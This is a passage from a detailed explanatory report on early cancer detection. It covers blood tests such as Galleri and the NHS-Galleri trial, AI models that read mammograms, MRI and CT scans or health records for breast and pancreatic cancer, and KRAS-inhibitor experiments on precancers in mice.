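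Researchers guard against this by leaving some people out of the training and testing the model on them afterwards. The test works only if those people had no influence on the model. If the researcher picked the 80 lucky measurements by looking at all ten people and only then set two aside, the model would probably classify both correctly, but that wouldn't show that it works on anyone else. This mistake, called leakage, can also happen when one sample from a person is used for training and another for testing.

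The model gives each person a score, and researchers must choose the threshold above which the test counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also produces more false positives. A small study makes it hard to set the threshold precisely. With 395 controls and a specificity of 98%, only eight controls score above the threshold, so a few unusual volunteers can shift it. Even if none of 300 controls tests positive, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1%.

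Researchers should then lock the test by fixing the laboratory method, the model and the threshold before trying it on new people. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the new results, those results become part of the training data.

To develop Galleri, GRAIL first compared several ways of analysing cell-free DNA and found that methylation worked best. It then built a test around selected methylation sites and tried it on a separate group of people with and without cancer. The specificity was 99.5%. The sensitivity was 51.5% overall but depended heavily on the cancer's stage.

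| Stage | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| I | 16.8% |
| II | 40.4% |
| III | 77.0% |
| IV | 90.1% |

A test's overall sensitivity therefore depends on the mix of cancer stages in the study. If a quarter of the cancers were at each stage, these figures would give an overall sensitivity of 56%. If 70% were at stage I and 10% at each of the others, it would be 33%.

A test also has to work in people with no symptoms. *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence* describes two studies that examined this. DETECT-A gave a test called CancerSEEK to 10,006 women aged 65–75. The test was the first sign of cancer in 26 of them, but only 19.4% of women with a positive result had cancer. In PATHFINDER, 6,662 people aged 50 and over took a methylation test, and 38% of those with a positive result had cancer. Studies like these can show that a test finds unsuspected cancers, but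 they can't show that it saves lives.

### Inflammation that looks like cancer

In August 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University introduced MIGHT (Multidimensional Informed Generalized Hypothesis Testing), a machine learning method for studies with many measurements but few patients. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Method Advances Reliability of AI with Applications in Medical Diagnostics* (2025) explains that MIGHT uses tens of thousands of decision trees. Each tree sorts people with yes-or-no questions, such as whether their share of short fragments is above a certain level. The method checks its accuracy on different subsets of the data, so researchers can judge how much to trust its results.

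The team tested MIGHT on blood from 352 people with advanced cancer and 648 people without cancer, comparing 44 sets of features. The best set, based on abnormal numbers of chromosomes, detected 72% of the cancers at a specificity of 98%. Because all the cancers were advanced, this result doesn't show how well the test would detect early ones. Choosing the best of 44 sets can also exaggerate its performance. The researchers want further trials before doctors use the method.

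The researchers also applied an extended version, CoMIGHT, to 125 people with early breast cancer, 125 with early pancreatic cancer and 500 without cancer. It detected the pancreatic cancers more often than the breast cancers. Combining several kinds of features seemed to help detect breast cancer.

In a companion study, Christopher Douville, Samuel Curtis and their colleagues found by accident that fragment patterns previously linked to cancer also occur in people with lupus, other autoimmune diseases, and blood clots in the veins. Everyone with the abnormal patterns had raised markers of inflammation, whichever disease they had. The patterns may therefore come from inflammation, which often accompanies cancer, rather than from the cancer itself.

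Other evidence supports this. In lupus, more cells die than usual and the body is slow to clear away their DNA, according to *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*. Scientists first reported high levels of cell-free DNA in people with lupus in 1966. The long-read sequencing study also attributes most fragment shortening to inflammation. It cites an analysis in which a fragment's length only weakly predicted whether it came from a tumour, with an area under the curve of 0.51–0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

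The Johns Hopkins team added data on inflammation to MIGHT's training, which reduced but did not eliminate the false positives from other diseases. The researchers would have missed the problem if they had compared cancer patients only with healthy volunteers. The problem could be worse for precancers, because a carrier's arthritis or recent infection might easily mask the faint reaction to a STIC.

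### Penn's test for pancreatic cancer

In January 2026, Kenneth Zaret of Penn and colleagues reported a simpler test that measures four proteins. Doctors already use one of them, CA19-9, to monitor patients with pancreatic cancer. According to the National Cancer Institute, CA19-9 is a poor screening test on its own because pancreatitis and blocked bile ducts can raise it, and some people do not produce it. Zaret's group had previously tried adding a second protein, THBS2, which was also higher in the cancer patients in the vesicle study. The group then searched stored blood samples and found two more, ANPEP and PIGR, that were raised in early-stage patients.

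The study used 537 samples from the Mayo Clinic and 135 from Penn's hospital, taken from healthy people and patients with pancreatic cancer or benign pancreatic disease. The sensitivities below come from the American Association for Cancer Research's summary, *Investigational Blood Biomarker Panel May Improve Detection of Pancreatic Cancer*.

| Cancers detected | Four proteins | CA19-9 alone |
|---|---|---|
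| All stages | 91.9% | 82.7% |
| Stages I and II | 87.5% | 76.2% |

The panel had a false-positive rate of 5%. Its advantage over CA19-9 was statistically significant for all stages combined. The advantage was larger in early cancers, at 11.3 percentage points, but could have been due to chance because fewer patients had early cancer.

The test's area under the curve for distinguishing early cancers from healthy controls was 0.97 in the Mayo samples and 0.96 in the Penn samples. It fell to 0.87 in the Mayo samples when the controls had harmless pancreatic disease, which doctors would also need the test to tell apart from cancer.

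The study did not include people at increased risk, such as BRCA carriers. A false-positive rate of 5% would also be high for yearly screening. Among 10,000 carriers, 20 of whom had early pancreatic cancer, the panel would flag 17 or 18 of the 20 and about 500 of the others. Zaret suggests using the panel to decide which high-risk people would benefit from a scan. A false alarm would then do less harm than if it led straight to surgery.

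All the patients with cancer already had a diagnosis, and markers often perform much worse before that point. *Prediagnostic blood biomarkers for pancreatic cancer* describes another four-marker panel, also including CA19-9, whose area under the curve was 0.97 at diagnosis but 0.71 in samples from the four years before. A five-marker panel had an area of 0.91 in the last year before diagnosis, which fell to 0.78 when the researchers included samples from up to four years before. Zaret says results for THBS2 before diagnosis have been mixed. Nobody has shown that the Penn panel can detect a PanIN.

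A test with only four measurements has little need for elaborate machine learning, since a simple weighted score can combine them. The Grays' gift does not appear to have funded this test. AACR lists the National Institutes of Health, the Mayo Clinic's cancer centre and several charities among the funders, but neither the Gray Foundation nor the Basser Center.

Other groups are working on similar tests for people at high risk. *A High Performing Biomarker Signature* (2025) reports a blood test that detected more pancreatic cancers than CA19-9 alone, including in people who make little CA19-9.

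### The NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri was the first test for many cancers at once to go through a randomised screening trial. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. GRAIL paid for the trial and was responsible for its design and analysis, working with a British cancer trials unit.

The researchers recruited people aged 50–77 who had no suspected cancer and invited them to give blood three times, a year apart. They tested the blood of a randomly chosen half and stored the samples from the other half. Only people who tested positive learned their result, and the NHS then referred them for urgent investigation. Everyone could still have the usual NHS screening.

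The main question was whether testing would reduce the number of stage III and IV cancers. Counting deaths instead would have taken much longer. The researchers chose 12 types of cancer that cause over 60% of cancer deaths, including ovarian and pancreatic cancer. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, written before the results, called the use of cancer stage as the main measure unprecedented and questioned how to interpret it after only three years.

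The researchers had expected a fall of about 20% in late-stage cancers. Instead, the tested group had 301 per 100,000 people a year and the untested group had 293, a ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14).

The totals hide a shift between stages. The next table counts people with one of the 12 cancers in two groups of about 71,000.

| Stage at diagnosis | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
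| I or II | 647 | 559 |
| III | 360 | 287 |
| IV | 341 | 394 |

The tested group had 53 fewer people with stage IV cancer than the untested group, but 73 more with stage III and 88 more with stage I or II. Some cancers that would have reached stage IV may have been diagnosed at stage III instead. Sasieni and colleagues think the other extra cases are probably cancers that will appear later in the untested group, in which case the totals should converge over time. If they do not, some of the extra cases may be overdiagnosis. The researchers consider this unlikely but have not yet published that analysis.

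The results also changed from one round to the next. A ratio below 1 means fewer cancers in the tested group.

| Round | Stages III and IV together (95% interval) | Stage IV alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) |
| Second | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) |
| Third | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) |
| All three | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) |

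Supporters of the test emphasise the results in the right-hand column. On the NHS-Galleri website, Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, calls a reduction of more than 20% in stage IV cancers "clinically meaningful". That figure applies to the second and third rounds; across the whole trial, the reduction was 14%, and the confidence interval just includes no difference. The trial also failed on its main result, and its plan ruled out formal tests of any other result in that case, so the fall in stage IV cancers is promising but needs confirming.

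The improvement in the left-hand column may also partly offset the earlier excess. If the first round found some stage III cancers ahead of time, those cancers could not appear again in later rounds.

### Does Galleri detect cancer early?

*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test gave 1,801 positive results over three rounds, 937 of them (52%) in people who had cancer. Specificity was about 99.5% throughout, as in GRAIL's earlier study. The test's first prediction of where the cancer had started was right for 87% of the people with cancer.

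Sensitivity was much lower than the 51.5% in the earlier study. Among people diagnosed with cancer within a year of being tested, the test flagged 37.2% in the first round, 27.1% in the second and 26.7% in the third. The first round finds cancers that have built up over several years, so the later figures are a better guide for someone who takes the test every year. For the 12 chosen cancers, sensitivity was 63.4% in the first round and about 50% in the other two.

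Of the cancers the test found, 39% were at stage I or II, compared with 67% of those it missed. These counts imply that the test flagged 366 of the 1,779 people whose cancer was at stage I or II at diagnosis, or about a fifth. This figure is rough because a cancer can grow between the test and the diagnosis, which is why Neal and colleagues do not calculate sensitivity by stage. Prostate and breast cancers made up almost half of the cancers the test missed.

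Some of the false positives may have been early signs of cancer. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds, and in 44 of them the cancer was where the test had predicted. Doctors had probably been unable to find at least some of these cancers when they first looked.

In the Galleri trial, 3,637 people in the tested group were diagnosed with cancer by any route, 7% more than the 3,400 in the untested group. The common claim that Galleri multiplies the number of cancers found holds only for cancers found by screening. Screening of all kinds found four times as many in the tested group (1,173) as in the untested group (290), but doctors also find cancers when people have symptoms. Most of the cancers Galleri found would have come to light during the trial anyway. Finding them sooner may still have helped, and 21% fewer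 people in the tested group learned they had cancer through an emergency.

*Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that an editorial published alongside the main results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. The next day, GRAIL (2026) announced that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had voted in favour of the test. They voted 10–0 that it was safe, 6–4 that it was effective and 7–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks, according to *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (Disabled World, 2026), which carried the company's announcement. One member changed his vote twice, according to *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* (McGill Office for Science and Society).

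The same advisers wanted GRAIL to drop the word "early" from its claims, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026). The FDA also said it would not consider clinical benefit when deciding whether to approve Galleri. Approval would therefore mean that the test can detect cancer with acceptable risks, but would leave open whether people who take it live longer. The FDA does not appear to have announced its decision yet.

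The researchers plan to repeat their comparison of late-stage cancers with another 12 months of data. They will also compare deaths from cancer three and six years after the last visits, although the trial may be too small to show a difference. Given the results of UKCTOCS, those figures matter more than the number of early diagnoses.

### Ovarian cancer, carriers and precancers

Galleri found 34 ovarian and 36 pancreatic cancers in the trial. Of the women whose results pointed to the ovary, 93.3% had cancer. The trial's website reports more early-stage ovarian and pancreatic cancers in the tested group, but the trial was too small to show whether testing helps with any one type of cancer.

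Neal and colleagues report that 58% of participants had a parent, sibling or child with cancer, but not how many had a BRCA mutation. Some carriers probably took part, but the published results cannot show how well the test worked for them. Participants also had to be at least 50, and most carriers have to decide about surgery before that age.

None of the published results describes a STIC or a PanIN. The trial identified cancers through a national registry, so a woman with a positive test and an undiscovered STIC would have counted as a false positive.

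Galleri may have detected one kind of precancer. *Multi-cancer early detection utilizing blood-based genomics* looked back at 1,735 people who joined PATHFINDER at a single institution. Fifteen had a positive result but no cancer diagnosis, and the researchers linked six of those results to monoclonal B-cell lymphocytosis, a build-up of abnormal white blood cells that can lead to leukaemia. Unlike the cells of a STIC or a PanIN, these cells circulate in the blood and can release their DNA directly into it.

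## Machine learning on scans and health records

Hospitals already hold scans and health records for millions of people, and machine learning can search these for signs of cancer that doctors miss. The best evidence comes from mammograms. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists detected more cancers with AI support. Much less is known about how well these tools work for BRCA carriers.

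### Finding a cancer and predicting one

It is much harder for a model to predict whether a woman whose scan looks normal will develop cancer in the next few years than to detect a cancer already in the image.

Several AI systems detected cancer on Norwegian mammograms with an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.93, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a comparison of models that predict breast cancer over five years. The best, Mirai, had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a conventional risk model.

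Three programs built only to detect cancer scored 0.63–0.65 in the same comparison, almost as high as Mirai. Some of the "predicted" cancers may therefore have already been in the breast, but too small or faint for a radiologist to notice.

Scans of healthy tissue can also help predict cancer. Despina Kontos of Columbia University and colleagues found six texture patterns in mammograms that were associated with later breast cancer in both white and Black women, according to Columbia's *Predicting Cancer's Path*.

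### From pixels to a risk score

A mammogram is stored as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A convolutional neural network slides small filters across this grid. A simple filter might subtract the pixel values on its left from those on its right, which gives a large number at an edge and almost zero in even tissue. Later layers combine these results into more complex shapes. The filters are not designed by hand but adjusted during training until the network's scores fit the patients' outcomes.

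*Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes how Mirai does this. Its developers trained it on 210,819 mammography exams from Massachusetts General Hospital. It takes the four standard pictures, two of each breast, turns each into a list of numbers and combines the lists. It then estimates the woman's usual risk factors and calculates her risk for each of the next five years:

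risk by year k = f(B + H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ)

B is a starting level, each H is the risk added in one year, and f converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. No H can be negative, so a woman's five-year risk is never lower than her two-year risk.

Researchers judge such a model by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks people by risk, and its calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match actual cancer rates. They measure discrimination with the AUC or the C-index, a similar score that also takes into account how soon each person developed cancer. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 women a risk of 3%, about 30 of them should develop cancer. Halving all its predictions would make them too low without changing the ranking. Calibration is especially important for carriers, because the case for a mastectomy depends on how high the risk is.

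Mirai's raw scores are not probabilities. Before using Mirai on new patients, one American team ran it on 114,229 of its own older mammograms and set the threshold at the top 10% of scores, according to *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*.

Discrimination can also vary from place to place. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai's C-index, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.76–0.81 in tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a C-index of only 0.63 in 3,110 Mexican women, and 0.55 on one brand of mammography machine. The margins of error are wide because only 76 of these women developed cancer.

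### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial, tested AI for detecting breast cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10.

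AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial's main question was whether AI support would affect interval cancers, which are found between screenings and tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues answered it in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates in the first row below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

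| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than about 2 cm | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, and decided in advance that "much worse" meant 20% more interval cancers. The result narrowly meets that standard because the whole confidence interval is below a 20% increase.

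The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but overdiagnosis would also raise sensitivity, which here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening.

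AI probably found many of the extra cancers earlier, since they would have been visible at the next screening. Others may be overdiagnosis. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and confined to the breast, with no spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for ductal carcinoma in situ, where overdiagnosis is a bigger concern. There are no results on deaths so far. The next round of screening would be a good test, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

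### Breast scans of BRCA carriers

MASAI's participants had a median age of about 54 and came from the general population. Carriers start screening much younger and have a yearly MRI as well as a mammogram, so AI that works on MRI could matter more to them.

MRI detects up to 96% of early breast cancers in carriers, according to Healthcare in Europe, but radiologists can overlook tumours under 1 cm that look harmless. Carriers' tumours can grow to four or five times their volume in a year. At that rate, a tumour 10 mm across would have measured about 6 mm at the previous yearly scan.

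Researchers at Sheba Medical Center in Israel developed an AI tool for these small spots. They tested it on MRI scans of carriers whose tumours radiologists did not suspect until the next scan, and it classified about 65% of the tumours correctly. The result is promising, but doctors would also need to know how many harmless spots the tool flags, because each one could lead to a biopsy.

A larger study included high-risk women in general. The researchers trained a network on MRI scans of 52,598 breasts and found that it might detect cancer up to a year earlier, according to Healio's *AI may help detect breast cancer a year earlier than current methods* (2025). They also hope it could identify women who can safely skip a yearly scan. Skipping one would be riskier for carriers because their tumours grow fast.

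Other models show radiologists where on a scan a tumour may be. Felipe Oviedo of Microsoft and colleagues built one for breast MRI that outperformed earlier models in three groups of patients, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Tool Accurately Detects Tumors on Breast MRI*.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a risk model trained on the general population in which all the participants were carriers. The closest evidence is a study of 2,168 high-risk women who had both mammograms and MRI. Mass General's *Deep Learning Model Outperforms Traditional Models for Predicting Breast Cancer in Women* reports that screening found more cancers among women classed as at increased risk by a deep learning model than among those classed that way by two conventional models. The deep learning model might therefore rank carriers reasonably well too.

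Its calibration is more doubtful, because a carrier's faulty DNA repair may leave no trace on a mammogram. A model trained on women at average risk and given no information about her mutation could greatly underestimate her risk.

*Machine Learning Assessment of Background Parenchymal Enhancement in Breast Cancer* describes a study of a feature that seemed likely to signal risk, the brightness of normal breast tissue on MRI after an injection of dye. In high-risk women, 60 of whom developed cancer, this brightness did not predict the disease, but it was associated with false alarms at the first scan.

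AI could also help decide who gets an MRI. RSNA's *AI Has Potential to Flag Mammograms for Supplemental MRI* (2025) describes a Dutch study that used AI on mammograms to identify women who might benefit from one. This would change little for known carriers, who already qualify for MRI. For everyone else, the difficulty is capacity. Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at Cambridge, calculates that offering extra scans to 20% of screened women would require capacity for 440,000 people, according to RSNA's *AI Identifies Interval Breast Cancer*.

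### Pancreatic cancer on ordinary CT scans

Two large projects have tested whether AI can find pancreatic tumours better than radiologists. In one of them, PANORAMA, an AI system had an AUC of 0.92 on CT scans taken with contrast dye, compared with 0.88 for 68 radiologists from 12 countries, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*.

PANDA, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba and its partners, analyzes CT scans taken without dye. These scans show less detail but are common in hospitals. PANDA detected 92.9% of pancreatic lesions in 20,530 patients, with a specificity of 99.9%, as Cao, Xia and colleagues report in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*.

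A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has used PANDA in a clinical trial since November 2024. The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear* reports that PANDA had analysed over 180,000 scans. Newser's *AI Tool in China Catching Early Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) reports that it had found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them early. Zhu Kelei, a doctor at the hospital, said that AI had "100 percent" saved these patients' lives. This claim is too strong, because without a comparison group nobody can tell how long they would have lived otherwise. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, 180,000 scans would produce about 180 false alarms.

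Ajit Goenka of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues collected CT scans that radiologists had read as normal from 219 people who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer three months to about three years later, along with scans from 1,243 people who did not develop it. They trained a model called REDMOD on the scans of about two-thirds of these people and tested it on those of the other 493, 63 of whom were later diagnosed with the cancer.

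REDMOD flagged 73% of those 63 people, a median of 475 days before diagnosis, according to *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*. Radiologists who looked at the scans again flagged 39%. On scans from more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68% and the radiologists 23%, although few patients had scans that early.

The model also flagged about 19% of the people who did not develop cancer. Its threshold is set to maximise a figure called the Youden index:

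J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This weights sensitivity and specificity equally, however rare the disease is. In the test, where one person in eight later had cancer, about 36% of the alarms were correct. If 10,000 BRCA2 carriers had the scan and 100 of them developed pancreatic cancer within three years, REDMOD would flag 73 of the 100 and about 1,870 of the others, so 96% of the alarms would be false. That cancer rate is a high estimate, equivalent to spreading a 10% lifetime risk over 30 years.

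Doctors could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more cancers. Goenka told GI & Hepatology News, in *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before diagnosis*, that doctors have no agreed next step when AI flags a pancreas that looks normal. REDMOD also works on CT, while carriers usually have MRI or ultrasound of the pancreas.

Goenka's team designed it mainly for people with other warning signs, such as newly diagnosed diabetes. According to the Mayo Clinic, they plan to test it in patients at elevated risk in a study called AI-PACED, which will track early detection, false positives and clinical outcomes.

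### What REDMOD could be detecting

PanINs are microscopic, so REDMOD cannot be detecting them individually. It relies mostly on texture. Two patches of a scan can have the same average brightness even if one is smooth and the other speckled. Software outlines the pancreas, separates fine patterns from coarse ones with wavelet filters, and measures the texture at each scale. The filtering raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.82.

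The researchers say the model can identify stage 0 cancer, abnormal cells that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, but only a tissue sample can establish that. PanINs that progress probably take years to become cancer, so by 475 days before diagnosis many of these patients probably already had a small invasive tumour, which might have been the same shade as the surrounding tissue on the scan. The texture could also come from damage near the lesion, such as scarring or shrinkage behind a blocked duct.

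The researchers matched the two groups by age, but the people who developed cancer were 69 on average and the others were 64, according to the BMJ Group. The pancreas tends to shrink and become fattier with age, so the model may partly be detecting signs of aging rather than cancer.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance*, used the shape of the main pancreatic duct instead. A change in the duct ten years before diagnosis might be caused by PanINs or by long-term inflammation that makes cancer more likely. In either case, the change could help doctors decide whom to watch, but surgeons couldn't use it to decide where to operate.

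Another approach is to design a scan to detect a specific early change. With funding from the Grays, Moti Freiman and two Penn researchers are designing an MRI scan for iron in the fallopian tubes. The Grays are not among the published funders of MASAI or REDMOD.

### Health records as a sequence of codes

Health records could help doctors decide whom to scan. Hospitals record diagnoses as standard codes, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes, so a patient's history is a dated list of codes. Chris Sander of Harvard Medical School and colleagues adapted the methods behind language models, which predict the next word, to predict whether cancer would come next in the list.

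Their model first turns each code into a set of numbers, so that related illnesses can have similar numbers, and adds information about timing. It then weighs each code in light of the others. Weight loss, for example, might count for more if it follows a new diagnosis of diabetes. Finally, it estimates the risk of pancreatic cancer over several periods, from three months to five years.

The team's 2023 study used the records of 6.2 million Danish patients, almost 24,000 of whom had developed pancreatic cancer. The model predicted cancer within three years with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a model that ignored the order of the codes. Some of this accuracy came from symptoms such as jaundice just before diagnosis, when a doctor might already suspect cancer. Leaving out the last three months of codes reduced the AUC to 0.84.

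The study is best known for identifying a group whose risk of pancreatic cancer was 59 times the average. The group is the 1,000 people at highest risk out of a million over the age of 50. Harvard Magazine's *AI as Cancer Oracle?* gives the 59-fold figure as the risk within three years, but the study's figure is for 12 months. Only about 70 of the 1,000 would develop the disease in that time, because the average risk is so low.

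The Danish model did much worse on the records of American military veterans, with an AUC of 0.71. A new model trained on the veterans' records reached 0.78. Zheng (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, has since trained a model on veterans' medications as well as their diagnoses, with 19,426 cancer cases and about 15.9 million controls. Simpler models are also in development. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* describes one with five inputs: age, abdominal pain, weight change, change in a liver enzyme, and a measure of average blood sugar.

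### Records compared with BRCA mutations

Park, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, compared health records with inherited mutations as ways to find people at high risk. They used data from All of Us, a large American research programme, and measured "lift":

lift = share of flagged people with cancer / share of all people with cancer

For each cancer, the records model flagged the same number of people as the genetic test. The model used only diagnoses from at least a year before the cancer.

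| Cancer | Mutations | People flagged | Lift from mutations (95% interval) | Lift from records (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | BRCA | 0.4% | 5.9 (4.8–7.0) | 21.6 (20.1–23.1) |
| Ovarian | BRCA | 0.4% | 8.8 (3.2–14.5) | 25.1 (15.1–35.1) |
| Pancreatic | Several genes, including BRCA | 1% | 4.7 (1.4–8.1) | 15.3 (9.5–21.2) |

The comparison exaggerates the advantage of the records, which seem about three times as good as mutations at predicting cancer. The breast model's strongest predictors included carcinoma in situ and previous removal of a breast, which suggests that some of the women already had the disease. Preventive surgery also makes carriers less likely to develop cancer, which lowers the lift from mutations.

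Interception also depends on timing. A genetic test can identify a carrier at 25, decades before she is likely to have cancer, whereas a model based on health records needs a medical history. Newer models are better at predicting cancer further ahead. MOTOR, which learns general patterns from whole health records before researchers adapt it to cancer, predicted pancreatic cancer three years ahead with an AUC of 0.85.

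Park and colleagues also combined the two methods by flagging anyone who met either criterion. This finds more people at high risk, but it does not show whether health records can predict which carriers will develop cancer soonest. That prediction would be more useful to a carrier deciding when to have surgery.

### Trying the models on new patients

Few researchers have used these models to choose people for scans and then followed those people over time. *Implementation of risk prediction models using electronic health data for early detection* (Wu, Luong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that offered scans and CA19-9 blood tests to people with an estimated risk of pancreatic cancer of at least 1% over 18 months. Of the 1,251 eligible people, 102 (8.2%) enrolled. Ten needed further tests because of a scan finding, and 18% had a raised CA19-9 level at the start.

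The researchers consider the approach feasible but say they need to persuade more patients to take part. At a risk of 1%, a group of 102 people would include about one case of cancer on average, so the pilot was far too small to show any benefit.

A much larger study is testing two models called Prism on the records of 6.1 million Americans. The researchers are giving each person a risk score and waiting to see who develops pancreatic cancer. This will show how accurate the scores are, but not whether scanning the people with the highest scores would help them live longer. The study began in April 2023 and was due to finish in September 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Prospective Validation of an EHR-based Model to Predict Pancreatic Cancer Risk*, but no results seem to be available yet.

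## Drugs that attack precancers

A drug might destroy precancers that no scan can show. In March 2026, researchers at Penn reported that mice treated for precancers of the pancreas lived almost twice as long as mice treated only after tumours appeared. Nobody has yet shown that this works in people.

### Switching off KRAS

KRAS, the gene mutated in nearly all PanINs, makes a protein that acts as a switch for growth. A healthy cell turns the switch on to divide and then off again, but the mutations common in pancreatic cancer keep it on. For decades nobody could make a drug that blocked the protein. The first such drug reached patients in 2021, for a type of lung cancer.

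The Penn team tested two compounds from the California company Revolution Medicines. Both attach to KRAS while it is switched on. RMC-9945 blocks only the form produced by G12D, the most common KRAS mutation in pancreatic cancer. RMC-7977 blocks many mutant forms. It also attaches to normal KRAS and to two related proteins that healthy cells use, according to the review *KRAS*. Both are laboratory compounds. The company's similar drugs for people are called zoldonrasib and daraxonrasib.

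### Mice treated before they had tumours

Minh Than, Ben Stanger, Robert Vonderheide and their colleagues published the study in *Science* on March 12, 2026. They used KPC mice, which have cancer-causing mutations in the mouse versions of KRAS and TP53 in the pancreas. These mice have working immune systems and develop PanINs and then pancreatic cancer within months. The team first recorded how the disease developed in untreated mice so that they could start the drugs after PanINs had formed but before any tumours appeared.

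After ten days of treatment, the mice had fewer PanINs. Than, Dequiedt and colleagues confirmed this with CODA, which uses a neural network to label the tissue in thin slices of the pancreas and rebuilds the organ in 3D (*Active RAS inhibition intercepts pancreas cancer in mice*, cancer conference abstract, 2026). More of the remaining abnormal cells were dying than in untreated mice, so RMC-7977 seems to kill these cells as well as slow their growth. After 28 days, even fewer PanINs remained.

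The researchers gave some mice RMC-7977 for four weeks and others the drug every second week long term. They treated a third group only once tumours had appeared. The survival figures come from The ASCO Post's *Preclinical Study in Mice Addresses a Question*.

| Treatment | Median survival, treated | Median survival, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, before tumours | 199 days | 120 days |
| Every second week, starting before tumours | 376 days | 138 days |
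| Only after tumours appeared | 200 days | 138 days |

The long-term figures match those in the conference summary, but the four-week figures do not. An increase from 120 to 199 days is about 1.7-fold, whereas Than and colleagues give a 1.2-fold increase for four weeks of RMC-7977. RMC-9945 worked better than RMC-7977 over four weeks, according to the French Institut national du cancer's *Pancreatic Cancer Interception with RAS Inhibition Improves Survival*, so the 199-day figure may be for RMC-9945 instead.

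The difference matters because Vonderheide hopes patients could take a drug for a few weeks and then stop for years. A 1.2-fold increase on 120 days is only 24 extra days, less than the 62 days gained by treating tumours after they appeared. All the mice treated for four weeks eventually developed tumours, so a single short course delayed cancer in these mice but did not prevent it.

Long-term treatment had a much larger effect. The median time without a tumour was 329 days in treated mice and 105 days in untreated mice. This 224-day delay accounts for nearly all of the 238 extra days that treated mice lived. The oldest treated mouse lived about 600 days, which, according to Than, is close to the lifespan of a mouse without the KRAS mutation.

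Lead-time bias, which can make early diagnosis look better than it is, probably does not explain the result. The researchers seem to have counted survival in all three groups from the PanIN stage rather than from the day they found a tumour. The drug also worked in the mice treated late. Subtracting the 105 tumour-free days suggests that these mice lived about 95 days with a tumour, compared with 33 days for untreated mice. *Tumour-selective activity of RAS-GTP inhibition in pancreatic cancer* reported a 3.5-fold increase in an earlier test of RMC-7977 on KPC mice with tumours, which is close to this nearly threefold increase.

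But the mice treated early also took the drug for much longer. The experiment therefore shows that early, prolonged treatment is better than late treatment, but not how much of the benefit came from starting early.

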